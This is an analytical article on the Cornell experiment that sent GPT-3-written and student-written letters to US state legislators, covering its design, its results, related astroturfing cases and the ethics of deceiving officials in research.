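# Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner's field experiment on AI-written letters to legislators

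## What did the experiment set out to test, and how was it done?

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, two political scientists at Cornell University, ran a field experiment (a randomised experiment in a real setting) on about 7,100 US state legislators. They emailed the legislators letters on political issues from invented constituents. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI released that year, wrote the rest. Legislators answered 17.3% of the student-written letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones.

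The study appeared in *New Media & Society* on 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about four months and GPT-3 was already an old model. Kreps had been an early academic collaborator of OpenAI. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), Cornell's press release, quotes her wondering whether such models could produce "large volumes of emails that seem like they're coming from constituents" and so shift a legislature's agenda towards the interests of a foreign government. This would be a form of astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support by sending many messages that seem to come from independent citizens. Kreps also asked whether generative AI can "manipulate the agenda of elected leaders" in this way in her slides for a talk that May, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation* (Kreps, 2023). The experiment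 tests a narrower condition that must hold for such manipulation to work, which is that a legislator's office treats a machine-written letter much as it treats one from a person.

### Why a letter counts

In *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their Brookings account of the study, Kreps and Kriner point out that a letter, unlike a poll response, comes from someone who cared enough to write without being asked. Writing a letter takes effort, so a legislator who receives many letters about a bill can infer that it matters a good deal to the people writing. If a program can write the letters with almost no human effort, the legislator can no longer make that inference, even from the honest letters, because he or she can't distinguish them from the generated ones.

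The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician within the past year. She also cites four studies from 2009 to 2018 as evidence that such lobbying changes what legislators do. In The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, a former congressman from New York recalls that briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and phone calls.

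Email had already weakened the signal, though, well before language models became a concern. Cluverius (2017), in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, argued that technology had made messages easy to produce in bulk. He found that "lobbying message volume has no effect on legislator response", as quoted in the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*. If that is right, mass form letters had little influence by 2017, and a language model that only added more of them would not change much. But a model might be able to write thousands of letters that, unlike form letters, each look as if a person sat down and wrote them. Kreps and Kriner set out to test this possibility.

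### Two precedents

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data alike. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* reports 21.7 million online submissions between April and August. Only 6% were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of them all. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second.

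Repetition alone does not prove fraud, since many real people sign a text that a campaign offers them. The New York attorney general's office investigated where the comments came from. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the office found nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, and that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of them. Kreps and Kriner also mention one college student on the other side, who favoured net neutrality and used an automated script to send seven million fake comments.

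The methods were primitive. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, draws on an analysis by the researcher Jeff Kao to show how one campaign generated 1.3 million comments from sentence templates. One template had eight slots, and a program could fill each with any of three interchangeable phrases, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. An analyst who spots the slots can identify every version. (Cornell's press release mistakenly attributes the FCC comments to language models; the evidence in Pew and Weiss is of copying and word substitution.) Kreps explained in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) that the FCC could recognise the campaign because so few messages were unique, whereas a language model writes a new text each time.

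Max Weiss had already tried the version that is harder to catch. According to Harvard Gazette (2020), he was a 21-year-old undergraduate who had learned how much advocacy groups value the federal comment period and then noticed how easily bots could flood it. In October 2019 he took the smallest version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and trained it further on 18,896 real comments about earlier changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He replaced the names of other states, cities and governors with their Idaho equivalents. The model produced 179,034 comments. He read about 2,000 of them and kept the best 1,001. Over four days a program submitted these to the federal website collecting comments on a proposed Medicaid waiver for Idaho. They made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments there. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

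He also recruited online workers to judge whether each comment in a sample was written by a human or a machine. The 108 who had passed a test on easier examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than random guessing.

*‘Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes Weiss's experiment and warns that the same tools could produce letters to lawmakers. Kreps and Kriner had already sent theirs by then but had not yet published. According to the essay, Weiss's comments fooled the Medicaid administrators. His evidence is a little weaker than that, because the website accepted the comments and paid readers could not tell them from human-written ones, but he did not test how officials would judge them. An agency must by law consider every relevant comment, so accepting one reveals little about whether anyone there believed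 the author was real. A legislator's reply is more telling because legislators can ignore emails.

### Replies as a measure

Political scientists had been running correspondence audit studies on legislators for about a decade. In these studies, researchers send officials messages from invented people, vary some feature at random, and compare how often the officials answer. Butler and Broockman's *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?* (2011) set the pattern. They took the idea of contacting officials to test their responsiveness from Robert Putnam's *Making Democracy Work* (1993), and they randomly varied who seemed to be asking, as researchers on discrimination in hiring and housing had done. In October 2008 they emailed 4,859 state legislators, once each, for help registering to vote. Some of the emails came from "Jake Mueller" and others from "DeShawn Jackson", names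 that most Americans would read as white and black. When the email gave no hint of the sender's party, legislators answered 60.5% of Jake's messages and 55.3% of DeShawn's.

Butler and Broockman valued the measure for being objective, since an office either replies or doesn't. They also acknowledged that staff may write the replies, so they were studying an official email address and not necessarily the legislator. The same is true of the Cornell emails.

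Many others took up the method. Costa (2017), in *How Responsive are Political Elites?*, pooled 41 such experiments and found an average reply rate of 53%, with individual studies ranging from 19% to 79%. In 34 of the 41, the message asked for a service, often because researchers expected letters about policy to get fewer replies. Unlike helping someone register to vote, answering a letter on abortion may require an official to disagree with a voter.

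In their Cornell experiment, Kreps and Kriner sent letters about policy and varied who or what wrote them, whereas Butler and Broockman had varied the sender's name and, in some versions, the party the sender seemed to favour. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that busy legislators have to choose which emails to answer, and that they will favour one that seems to come from a real constituent over one that looks robotic or nonsensical. A much lower reply rate for the machine-written emails would therefore mean that offices recognise them, while a nearly equal rate would mean that they mostly do not. It is sensible to assume that replies reflect what offices believe about the sender, but the experiment has no direct record of what anyone thought while reading.

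### Writing the letters

The team chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health policy, policing and taxes. They wanted letters arguing a left-wing and a right-wing position on each, which made twelve combinations. Undergraduates associated with the Cornell Political Union, a student-run society, drafted the human letters. For the machine letters, the team gave GPT-3 twelve student letters, one per combination, and instructions such as "write a right-wing letter on gun control". According to Blackwood, they generated 100 letters for each combination, or 1,200 in all.

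Neither the Brookings article nor the Cornell release gives the number of letters the students wrote, beyond the twelve that were fed into GPT-3. If about half of the 32,398 emails were student-written, and if those twelve letters were the only ones used, each was sent roughly 1,350 times, compared with 13 or 14 times for each machine-written letter. One unusually good or bad student letter could then change the result for its issue. A larger set of student letters would reduce that risk.

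The phrase "training the system on 12 letters" is similarly unclear. The team may have pasted one or more letters into the prompt before the instruction, so that the model imitated them while its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stayed the same. Or they may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further so that its parameters adjust to the new texts, as Weiss did with GPT-2.

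The circumstances suggest that the letters were used as examples in the prompt rather than for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* announced that developers could fine-tune GPT-3 on 14 December 2021, well after the experiment. Twelve letters are also very few compared with Weiss's 18,896 comments. Advice in the thread *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, on OpenAI's developer forum, was that developers with enough training data could stop putting examples in the prompt, which suggests that someone with a dozen texts would still use them. However, Kreps's early collaboration with OpenAI might have given her access that ordinary developers lacked, and no published account settles the question. The answer would affect how alarming the experiment is, because pasting a letter into a prompt takes no technical skill.

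Weiss had discarded about half of the machine-written comments he read. Kreps and Kriner seem to have filtered much less, if at all, since some letters with obvious mistakes reached legislators.

The openings of two right-wing letters on gun control have been published. One starts "I was recently appalled by an interview on the News" and moves, rather confusingly, from an activist's remarks about school shootings to a plea against any new limits on gun owners. The other starts "I hope this letter finds you well", followed by thanks to the legislator for serving in a time of national turmoil and an argument that the pandemic and social unrest may make the right to own a firearm more necessary in daily life. In the Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner credit the "appalled" letter to a research assistant and the "finds you well" letter to GPT-3. The New Republic printed the same two paragraphs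 with the credits reversed.

One of the two articles must have swapped the labels. The experimenters wrote the Brookings version, which is some reason to trust it. But authors can mislabel their own examples, and the former congressman who wrote the other article is their colleague at Cornell and interviewed them both. Cornell's release quotes neither letter, so it remains unclear which article is right.

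### Sending them

Gothamist reports that the team made up senders' names by combining common first names from the Social Security Administration with common surnames from the Census Bureau. The names were plausible, but they did not come from each district's voter rolls, so an office that looked up a sender would probably have found nobody. John Kaehny, director of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, told Gothamist that a malicious sender could use a voter database and be much harder to catch. In that respect, the experiment was an easier test for legislators than a real campaign might be.

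To find a pace that would not get the letters flagged as spam, the researchers first telephoned about 30 legislators' offices in seven states and asked staff how many emails they received in a week. They settled on one email every other day. At that pace, sending each legislator about five emails would have taken about nine days, if the emails went out in a single run. Blackwood dates the experiment only to "throughout 2020".

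A Python program emailed the letters. Kreps and Kriner write in one place that they emailed legislators "randomly" and in another that the program sent human and AI letters "alternately". These are different procedures, and the Brookings article does not give the exact rule. Gothamist, drawing on the study, reports that legislators received equal numbers of the two kinds on average, with a random mix of left-wing and right-wing positions. Under either procedure, most offices would have received both kinds of letter, so differences between legislators, such as a bigger staff or a safer seat, should not explain much of any gap in replies.

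Sending several emails to each office yields more data than sending one, but an aide who notices one odd letter may read the next with suspicion, even if a student wrote it. Butler and Broockman's experiment did not carry this risk because it sent each office a single email.

Accounts differ slightly on the totals. Brookings and Gothamist both report 32,398 emails, while Kreps and Kriner, in a later 2023 essay, put the number at about 35,000. They give the number of legislators as roughly 7,200, and Gothamist gives it as more than 7,100. The most exact figure, 7,132, comes from Erickson's 2023 column *There Probably Needs to Be a Law*, but he is otherwise unreliable on the design, claiming that AI produced all of the messages and that some were handwritten. Sending 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators works out to about 4.5 per legislator, which Kreps and Kriner round to five. The larger email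 total might include messages that bounced (Butler and Broockman lost about 5% of theirs to dead addresses), but nobody has published that explanation.

The Brookings article, the Cornell release and the press reports do not give the date when the team stopped counting replies or specify whether automatic acknowledgements counted. Such acknowledgements would be sent equally often for student-written and AI-written letters, so the more of them the count includes, the less the response rates show about how anyone judged the letters.

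## How did legislators respond, and what does that show?

Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the student-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. A machine-written letter was thus about 11% less likely to get an answer. Kreps and Kriner's public accounts don't give the number of replies, but if each kind made up half of the 32,398 emails, offices sent about 2,800 replies to the students' letters and about 2,500 to GPT-3's.

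Blackwood reports that the researchers considered the gap statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but small in practical terms. A rough calculation supports the claim of significance. If every email counts as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 1.1 to 2.7 points. The emails were not independent, since each office got four or five of them and an office that answers one letter is more likely to answer the next. This probably affects the interval less than it might, because most offices received both kinds of letter, so an office that answered more of its mail raised both rates. The number of letters the students wrote is a bigger concern, because there may have been only a dozen and the interval doesn't account for so small a sample.

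Whether 11% is a small penalty depends on the comparison. In Butler and Broockman's experiment, DeShawn Jackson received between 8% and 9% fewer replies than Jake Mueller, a slightly smaller penalty than GPT-3's. The gap in percentage points was much larger, at about 5 points, because legislators answered most of the emails in that experiment. Butler and Broockman took their gap as evidence of discrimination, whereas Kreps and Kriner took theirs as evidence that offices mostly failed to notice a machine. Both readings can be right, because Butler and Broockman asked whether offices treated the two senders differently at all, while Kreps and Kriner asked whether offices were screening out machine-written letters. A loss of one reply in nine is far too small to suggest that they were.

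### Three issues with a gap and three without

The gap in response rates between human-written and machine-written letters varied across the six issues. On gun control and health policy, offices answered both kinds at nearly the same rate. On education they answered the machine-written letters more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. The lower overall response rate for machine-written letters came entirely from policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

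Kreps and Kriner put the gap on those three issues at 4% in their Brookings article, but at 2% on average in a later essay. By "%" they mean percentage points, as they do when they call the overall gap 2%. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, repeats the lower figure.

Only the higher figure, 4 points, fits the overall gap of 1.9 points. If each issue accounted for a sixth of the emails, three gaps of 4 points and three of roughly zero would average 2 points, and a slight lead for the AI-written emails on education would bring this down to the reported 1.9. With gaps of 2 points instead, the average would be 1 point at most. If the number of emails varied by issue, the lower figure could fit only if nearly all of them had been about policing, reproductive rights and taxes. The chart of results by issue in Kreps's slides also supports the higher figure, because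 its scale extends to −6%, about as far as the margin of error around a 4-point gap would reach. The 2% in the essay may be the overall figure in the wrong place.

In the Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner describe the reply rates for GPT-3's letters on these issues as "only 4% lower". But if offices answered about 17% of the student letters on these issues too (the public accounts give no separate rates), GPT-3's letters got nearly a quarter fewer replies. On half of the issues, then, something about the machine-written letters discouraged a fair number of offices from replying.

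The experiment was also too small to show whether the two kinds of letter did equally well on guns, health and education. With about 2,700 emails of each kind per issue, the margin of error on a single issue is about 2 percentage points either way. The measured gap on guns was zero, but the true penalty could be as large as the overall one. To get the margin down to half a point, Kreps and Kriner would have needed about 84,000 emails on guns alone, more than twice what they sent in total. Gothamist reports that on education, legislators "were more likely to respond to AI than humans". They did respond more often to the AI-written letters in this sample, but chance could easily account for the difference.

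Still, the penalty seems to differ by issue. If the true penalty were 1.9 points on all six issues, the results would rarely vary this much by chance. The difference may come mostly from the particular letters rather than the issues, since a dull student letter on guns and a persuasive one on taxes would produce the same pattern. Neither the Brookings article nor the Cornell release explains it.

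### Why were there so few replies?

Both rates are lower than the lowest among the 41 experiments that Costa pooled. Kreps told a meeting in May 2023 that the response rate had been low, according to minutes published by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2023).

The subject of the letters may be part of the reason. *A field experiment on legislators home styles*, by Butler, Karpowitz and Pope, analysed roughly 1,000 letters from real people to nearly 500 state and federal legislative offices. The offices were more responsive to requests for help than to letters about policy. The lowest response rate in Costa's collection, 19%, comes from one of the experiments by Butler and colleagues. But it is less clear that the pattern holds generally. In Costa's main model, there is almost no difference between the two kinds of message across all the experiments.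 In a second model, which adds fixed effects (terms that absorb differences between groups of experiments), requests for help have an advantage of 25 points.

The lack of a local address may matter more. In late 2010, state legislators received an email from an invented man who wanted help enrolling for unemployment benefits. They answered 55.5% of the emails when he named a city in their district, but 28.9% when he named a distant city in the same state. Some legislators in the Cornell experiment said afterwards that they had ignored emails from senders who did not identify themselves as local. If many offices did this, it would have lowered the reply rates for both the students' letters and GPT-3's.

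An early cut-off is a less likely explanation, since Costa found that experimenters who waited longer did not get noticeably more replies.

The low response rates also make the gap harder to interpret, because only offices that read a letter before deciding whether to answer can contribute to it. Suppose, for illustration, that routine acknowledgements made up 10 percentage points of each rate. The rate of replies that reflect somebody's judgement would then be 7.3% for the students' letters and 5.4% for GPT-3's, a relative gap of 26% instead of 11%.

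Data on the quality of the replies would help settle this. In 19 of the 41 experiments Costa reviewed, researchers also judged whether replies were friendly or helpful, and the rate of "good" replies in those averaged 45%. In their public accounts, Kreps and Kriner report only whether an office replied. If GPT-3's letters drew more form responses and fewer personal ones, a count of replies would not show it.

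### From replies to belief

Kreps and Kriner's reasoning that a busy office would not answer a robotic message is persuasive. If offices had recognised GPT-3's letters and thrown them away, the reply rate would have fallen towards zero, but it was about a ninth lower than the rate for students' letters. Widespread filtering of machine-written text in 2020 therefore seems unlikely.

The letters written by students were also signed with the names of people who did not exist. An office that ignored one letter of each kind because it recognised neither name would have correctly identified two fake constituents without changing the gap in response rates. The experiment therefore measures how much less likely legislators are to answer a letter written by a machine when the sender is invented either way. It doesn't test whether they can tell real constituents from fake ones, which would have required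 a third set of letters from real residents of each district.

Summaries of the study often blur this distinction. Gothamist asked whether politicians could tell constituents' letters from a chatbot's and answered, "They couldn't." The New Republic concluded that elected leaders found artificial mail as authentic as the views of "flesh and blood correspondents". Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, more cautiously cite the study as showing that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" machine-generated from human communication.

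Even the cautious interpretation depends on the assumption that offices answer the letters they believe and ignore the ones they doubt. But an aide may answer a suspicious letter anyway, because a polite reply takes only a minute and ignoring a real voter could lose a vote. An office may also ignore a machine-written letter without suspecting a machine. GPT-3's letters may have been blander than the students', and people write bland letters too. The gap in response rates could therefore overstate or understate how often offices recognised machine text.

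An office may also believe a letter is genuine without the letter influencing the legislator. Staff can answer a letter the legislator never reads, and a legislator can read it without changing his or her mind, let alone a vote. A letter that gets no reply may still have influence, because the office may add it to its count of constituents for and against a bill. For the kind of astroturfing that Kreps and Kriner fear, this count matters more than the reply, but their experiment did not measure that count.

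### What the legislators wrote back

A few of the replies are public, including one to a machine-written email supporting reproductive rights. The email came from "Margaret", who claimed to be 15 and to have a good friend who had become pregnant and had an abortion. According to Gothamist, the legislator greeted her personally and thanked her for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care. Somebody in the office had read the letter, understood its request and apparently believed the girl was real, which is the outcome that worried Kreps and Kriner.

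The reply to "Rebecca Johnson" is harder to classify. GPT-3 had written a right-wing letter on gun control in which Rebecca introduced herself as "a single father raising a daughter". The conservative legislator who received it agreed with her about the Second Amendment and asked to meet in person, but also wrote, "Hello Rebecca, I am confused. You say you are a single father?" The legislator then suggested an innocent explanation, that some names, such as Corey and Leslie, can belong to a man or a woman.

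Rebecca's letter did as well as Margaret's in a count of replies, even though this legislator had noticed the kind of mistake that ought to reveal a machine. The reply shows some suspicion, though perhaps not of a machine, because in 2020 few people outside the field knew that a program could write such a letter. A mistyped or unusual name would have been a more natural guess. The request for a meeting would also have exposed the fraud quickly, since nobody could have attended.

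Kreps and Kriner report that GPT-3 had particular trouble keeping its right-wing letters on gun control ideologically consistent. Their example, a letter from a "rifle owner and hunter" that goes on to call gun ownership a constitutional right, is hardly contradictory. Despite the reported trouble, gun control was one of the issues on which GPT-3's letters got as many replies as the students'. Perhaps the inconsistencies were rare, or confined to the right-wing half of the letters. Or perhaps offices answered in spite of them, as Rebecca's correspondent did, in which case the reply rate is a poor measure of whether a letter seemed wrong.

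After the experiment, when the researchers revealed the deception, several legislators wrote back to explain what had made them doubt some of the emails. The New Republic and Blackwood describe three clues:

- The sender did not mention living in the district, or the letter had no local detail.
- The legislator did not know the name. Some represented districts so small that they could spot a fake from this alone.
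- The language was too formal. One legislator from a less affluent district wrote that constituents there "write like they talk", and so treated the stiffer letters as spam or as mail from outside the district.

Kreps told Blackwood that it was "heartening" to hear how well many legislators knew their constituents' voices. But two of the three clues have little to do with whether a machine wrote the letter. The students' letters also went out under invented names, and they probably had little local detail as well, if a handful of texts went to legislators all over the country. These clues identify someone who is not a constituent, so offices that relied on them would have ignored both kinds of letter about equally. Only the formal language might separate GPT-3 from the students, though politically active Cornell undergraduates may not write the way people talk in a poorer district either.

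People's own accounts of how they spot machine text may also be unreliable. The few legislators who wrote back were self-selected, and they already knew that some of the letters were fake. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which Jeff Hancock, an expert on deception, and his collaborators showed people text samples from three social media platforms. Participants were poor at telling human writing from AI writing, but they largely agreed with one another about which was which. A legislator who remembers dismissing a stilted letter as machine-written may well have dismissed one written by a student.

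Knowing the district is a sounder defence because it does not depend on recognising machine-written text. It works best for state legislators with few constituents. The researchers told Blackwood that members of Congress would find local clues harder to use, since they represent far too many people to know by name.

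## Was it right to deceive the legislators?

Kreps and Kriner did not ask the legislators for consent. They sent each office about five emails from people who did not exist, and reading or answering them took time that could have gone to real constituents. According to Gothamist, Kreps and Kriner acknowledge the ethical worry about deception in their study, and university regulators gave the design an extra review before the emails went out. The reviewers were presumably Cornell's institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that must approve research on human subjects. The press accounts don't describe what the reviewers asked for, or whether Kreps and Kriner changed anything in response.

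The researchers also debriefed legislators, telling them after the study what it was for and how they had been deceived. The New Republic reports that all state legislators were debriefed, while Gothamist reports that the researchers contacted "some legislators" to reveal what happened and hear their views. Both could be true if the team sent everyone a notice and then talked to a few. But if only some legislators heard from the team, the rest could have learned of the deception only from the press, about three years later. It is also unclear whether legislators could ask the researchers to delete their replies from the data.

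### The complaint from West Virginia

In September 2023 the columnist Erick Erickson wrote about Daniel Linville, who chairs the Technology and Infrastructure Committee in West Virginia's House of Delegates, and called him and his colleagues "victims" of the study. Linville told Erickson that he had questions about the invention of constituents, among other things, and could not get Kreps to answer them. In many state legislatures, members share a handful of staff, and some handle their own mail while working a full-time job, so the letters from fake constituents added to their work.

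Erickson's column gives only Linville's side, with no comment from Kreps, Kriner or Cornell. Its mistake about handwritten messages affects the complaint. Erickson stresses that legislators pay special attention to handwritten letters, but the researchers sent only emails, so they did not exploit that attention. He also says the senders claimed to live in the legislators' districts, although some legislators said they ignored the emails because the senders made no such claim.

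The main complaint, which none of this addresses, is about time. Legislators' offices sent roughly 5,300 replies. If each took ten minutes, which is an assumption because nobody measured it, the replies took about 880 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reading all 32,398 emails at a minute each would add 540 hours.

Replying took an average of about seven and a half minutes per legislator across more than 7,100 legislators, which is hard to call a serious burden. But an office that answered all five emails spent 50 minutes on them, while one that ignored them spent almost no time, so the burden fell mainly on the offices that take the most care with their mail.

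### Can researchers deceive the powerful?

The practical argument for deception is that the experiment could not have worked without some. Aides who know that fake letters are coming will look for them, and their replies will no longer show how the office treats ordinary mail.

There is also an argument from the legislators' position. The American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted new ethical guidance on 4 April 2020, the year of the experiment. APSA's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* generally asks researchers to get informed consent, but accepts that covert or deceptive research on powerful people may sometimes be permissible, because officials answer to the public in ways that ordinary citizens do not. The guidance separates four kinds of deception:

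- **Identity:** who the researchers are.
- **Activity:** what they are doing.
- **Motivation:** why they are doing it.
- **Misinformation:** false information about the state of the world.

Kreps and Kriner's emails involved at least the first three. The email from "Margaret", the 15-year-old whose friend had had an abortion, arguably involved the fourth as well, since a legislator could have taken her story as evidence of what was happening to girls in the district.

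The argument from accountability applies less well to the Cornell experiment than to earlier ones. Butler and Broockman were looking for racial discrimination, which officials would be unlikely to admit to in an interview. An office fooled by a GPT-3 letter has done nothing wrong, and would probably like to know that it can be fooled. The experiment resembles the fake phishing emails that companies send their staff to see who clicks, except that the employer has agreed to those tests. Its justification therefore has to rest on the value of the warning, and much less on the public's right to check up on its representatives.

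APSA also insists that researchers "cannot outsource ethical reflection to review boards". One board's approval does little to settle whether an experiment is ethical, because another board may judge the same design differently. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (Helboe Pedersen, Louwerse and Zittel, 2021) describes how teams in four European countries proposed the same experiment, in which they would email national politicians while posing as invented constituents. The German and Dutch boards approved it after some questions. The British board approved it only with a debriefing that let politicians withdraw. The Danish board required politicians to opt in before the researchers could look at any data, and the Danish team gave up.

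### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Whether such deception is acceptable depends heavily on who the subjects are, as a later case shows. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without telling anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the personas the researchers' accounts used, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months.

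Like the Cornell team, the Zurich researchers passed off machine-written text as the words of invented people, did not ask for consent, and argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. But their subjects were private individuals discussing their own beliefs on a forum that banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers were trying to change those beliefs. Kreps and Kriner's letters argued for policies, but the two researchers wanted a reply from each legislator, and answering strangers' letters is part of a legislator's job. The Zurich team was more careful in one respect, because they checked every comment for harm before posting it, whereas some of GPT-3's letters went out with obvious mistakes.

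Zurich's ethics committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed it. In their instructions to the model, they also falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

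After the moderators complained, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it judged the risks to users minimal and declined to block publication, saying the findings were important. The researchers then decided not to publish, which the university told Research Live they did "of their own accord" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Kreps and Kriner published their study, which had gone through extra review before they sent anything.

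### What people think of such studies

Consent matters less if the subjects would have given it anyway, so some political scientists have asked people what they think of such studies. *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians* (John, Kim and Soto-Tamayo, 2023) builds on a survey by Scott Desposato, who in 2015 described hypothetical experiments to US adults and to political scientists. In some versions the subjects had agreed to take part, and in others the researcher posed as a private citizen. Both groups disliked deception and the lack of consent. Lack of consent lowered the average acceptability rating, on a seven-point scale, by 1.82 points among nearly 1,600 scholars and 0.72 points among 3,000 members of the public. Debriefing the subjects afterwards made no difference to either group's ratings.

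The Cornell experiment had most of the features that lowered those ratings, including invented senders and taking up people's time. Respondents were more forgiving when a study had a clear public benefit, such as exposing discrimination. They might have seen a similar benefit in testing whether machines can impersonate voters, but the survey did not include a study of that kind.

John and colleagues got a much friendlier response in Britain. In December 2021 they showed each of 8,040 adults one of seven scenarios, six of which involved a researcher studying how Members of Parliament (MPs) answer their mail. People approved of all six about equally, at around 5.6 out of 7, whether the researcher invented constituents, recruited real ones or got the MPs' agreement first. Among those who read the simplest version, with invented constituents and no debriefing, 62% would have been glad for their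 own MP to be in the study and 11% would have preferred their MP not to be. The seventh scenario, in which a journalist posed as a constituent to get a story, scored 4.66. Voters don't seem to mind researchers testing their representatives, though the voters aren't the people being deceived.

Politicians may see it differently. Naurin and Öhberg (2019), in *Ethics in Elite Experiments*, asked 1,864 Swedish politicians and 3,755 citizens to rate six research practices, such as failing to report results, from 1 (very problematic) to 7 (completely unproblematic). The politicians were only slightly more critical, averaging 3.49 to the citizens' 3.70, and the questions were about surveys that people had chosen to answer, not fake letters. Still, the result counts against the common assumption that politicians can put up with more than other people.

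### The price of telling them

British MPs objected to the closest parallel to the Cornell study, the British part of the four-country project. In *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*, Campbell and Bolet (2021) describe how they emailed all 650 MPs twice in November and December 2020, posing as constituents worried about the economic effects of the pandemic. They then sent the debriefing that their ethics committee at King's College London had required. The BBC's *Fake emails sent to MPs totally unacceptable* reports that the Speaker of the House of Commons called the emails "totally unacceptable". A quarter of the House, 161 MPs, withdrew their data.

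One MP estimated that staff had wasted 650 hours on the emails, according to the Daily Express' *Jacob Rees Mogg 'appalled' after MPs' staff wasted 650 hours*. That is half an hour per email, which looks high, because most of the replies only asked for a postal address. At half an hour per reply, the total for the Cornell emails would be about 2,650 hours instead of 880.

Campbell and Bolet apologised for the effect on MPs' staff and regretted the timing, but they still hold that studies of this kind on elected officials should not require consent. They also point out that two earlier British experiments with MPs had no debriefing and caused no scandal. It is uncomfortable that researchers benefit from keeping quiet. Kreps and Kriner deserve some credit for debriefing legislators, which was riskier, and legislators sent them useful letters about what had given the fakes away.

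Debriefing legislators can also make them distrust real mail, a problem that bears directly on the subject of the study. A legislator who learns that five recent correspondents were invented has reason to doubt the next five, who may be real. Kriner told The New Republic that officials now have "strong incentives to be skeptical" of what they can learn from email. How much the experiment added to that distrust is unknown. If real campaigns of machine-written mail were coming, an early warning from a university was a fairly harmless way for legislators to learn of them.

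### Could they have deceived less?

King's College London commissioned an outside review led by a former universities minister. In its response, *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents* (2022), the college endorsed using deception only if "no feasible and rigorous alternative is available". Crabtree and Dhima likewise argue in *Auditing ethics* that anyone judging such a study must ask what other methods could have found.

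One alternative is to recruit real constituents. Bischof, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents*, recruited 291 British voters who agreed to let the researchers send their MPs prepared letters expressing opinions the voters actually held. They sent 624 emails to 102 MPs. The MPs didn't know about the study, but the time they spent replying went to real constituents.

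Kreps and Kriner could have done something similar by finding voters with a view on an issue such as gun control and randomly assigning each one a letter written by a student or by GPT-3. This would have been more ethical, and it would also have improved the science, because offices could not have dismissed a letter for its unfamiliar name or missing local address. The drawback is the work of recruiting the voters. Campbell and Bolet rejected the idea for their own study partly because they would have needed 1,300 people.

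Landgrave (2021), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, went further and did without constituents. As Bischof and colleagues describe the design, he openly invited US state legislators to take a research survey in return for a donation to a scholarship fund, and randomly varied whether the fund was for Hispanic students. He found discrimination against Hispanics, which shrank when legislators believed their behaviour would be public. Landgrave could make an honest offer because he was studying how legislators treat a group of people. This approach would not have worked for Kreps and Kriner, because an email that openly comes from a researcher can't test whether an office would take it for a voter's.

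Daniel Butler, Broockman's co-author, has since proposed that researchers compensate the communities such studies may affect. In *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, he and Desposato call for researchers to donate time or money, register the donation in advance and give evidence of it when they publish. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 880 hours of replies to the Cornell emails would have required a donation of about $22,000.

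Butler and Desposato expect a bill like that to discourage needlessly large studies, and the Cornell experiment may have been larger than it needed to be. A rough calculation suggests that if offices had been recognising machine-written letters often enough to halve the replies, about 470 emails would have had a four-in-five chance of revealing the drop. Checking each of the six issues separately would have taken about 2,800. Kreps and Kriner sent more than eleven times the larger number. The extra emails mainly gave a more precise measure of a small overall gap in reply rates.

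## How was the study received, and has its warning come true?

Kreps and Kriner base their warning on the political scientist Robert Dahl's argument, from the early 1970s, that a democratic government has to keep responding to what its citizens want. Officials can't do that unless they know what citizens want. Polls help, but most people know little about particular policies, so Kreps and Kriner attach great importance to letters from those who care strongly about an issue.

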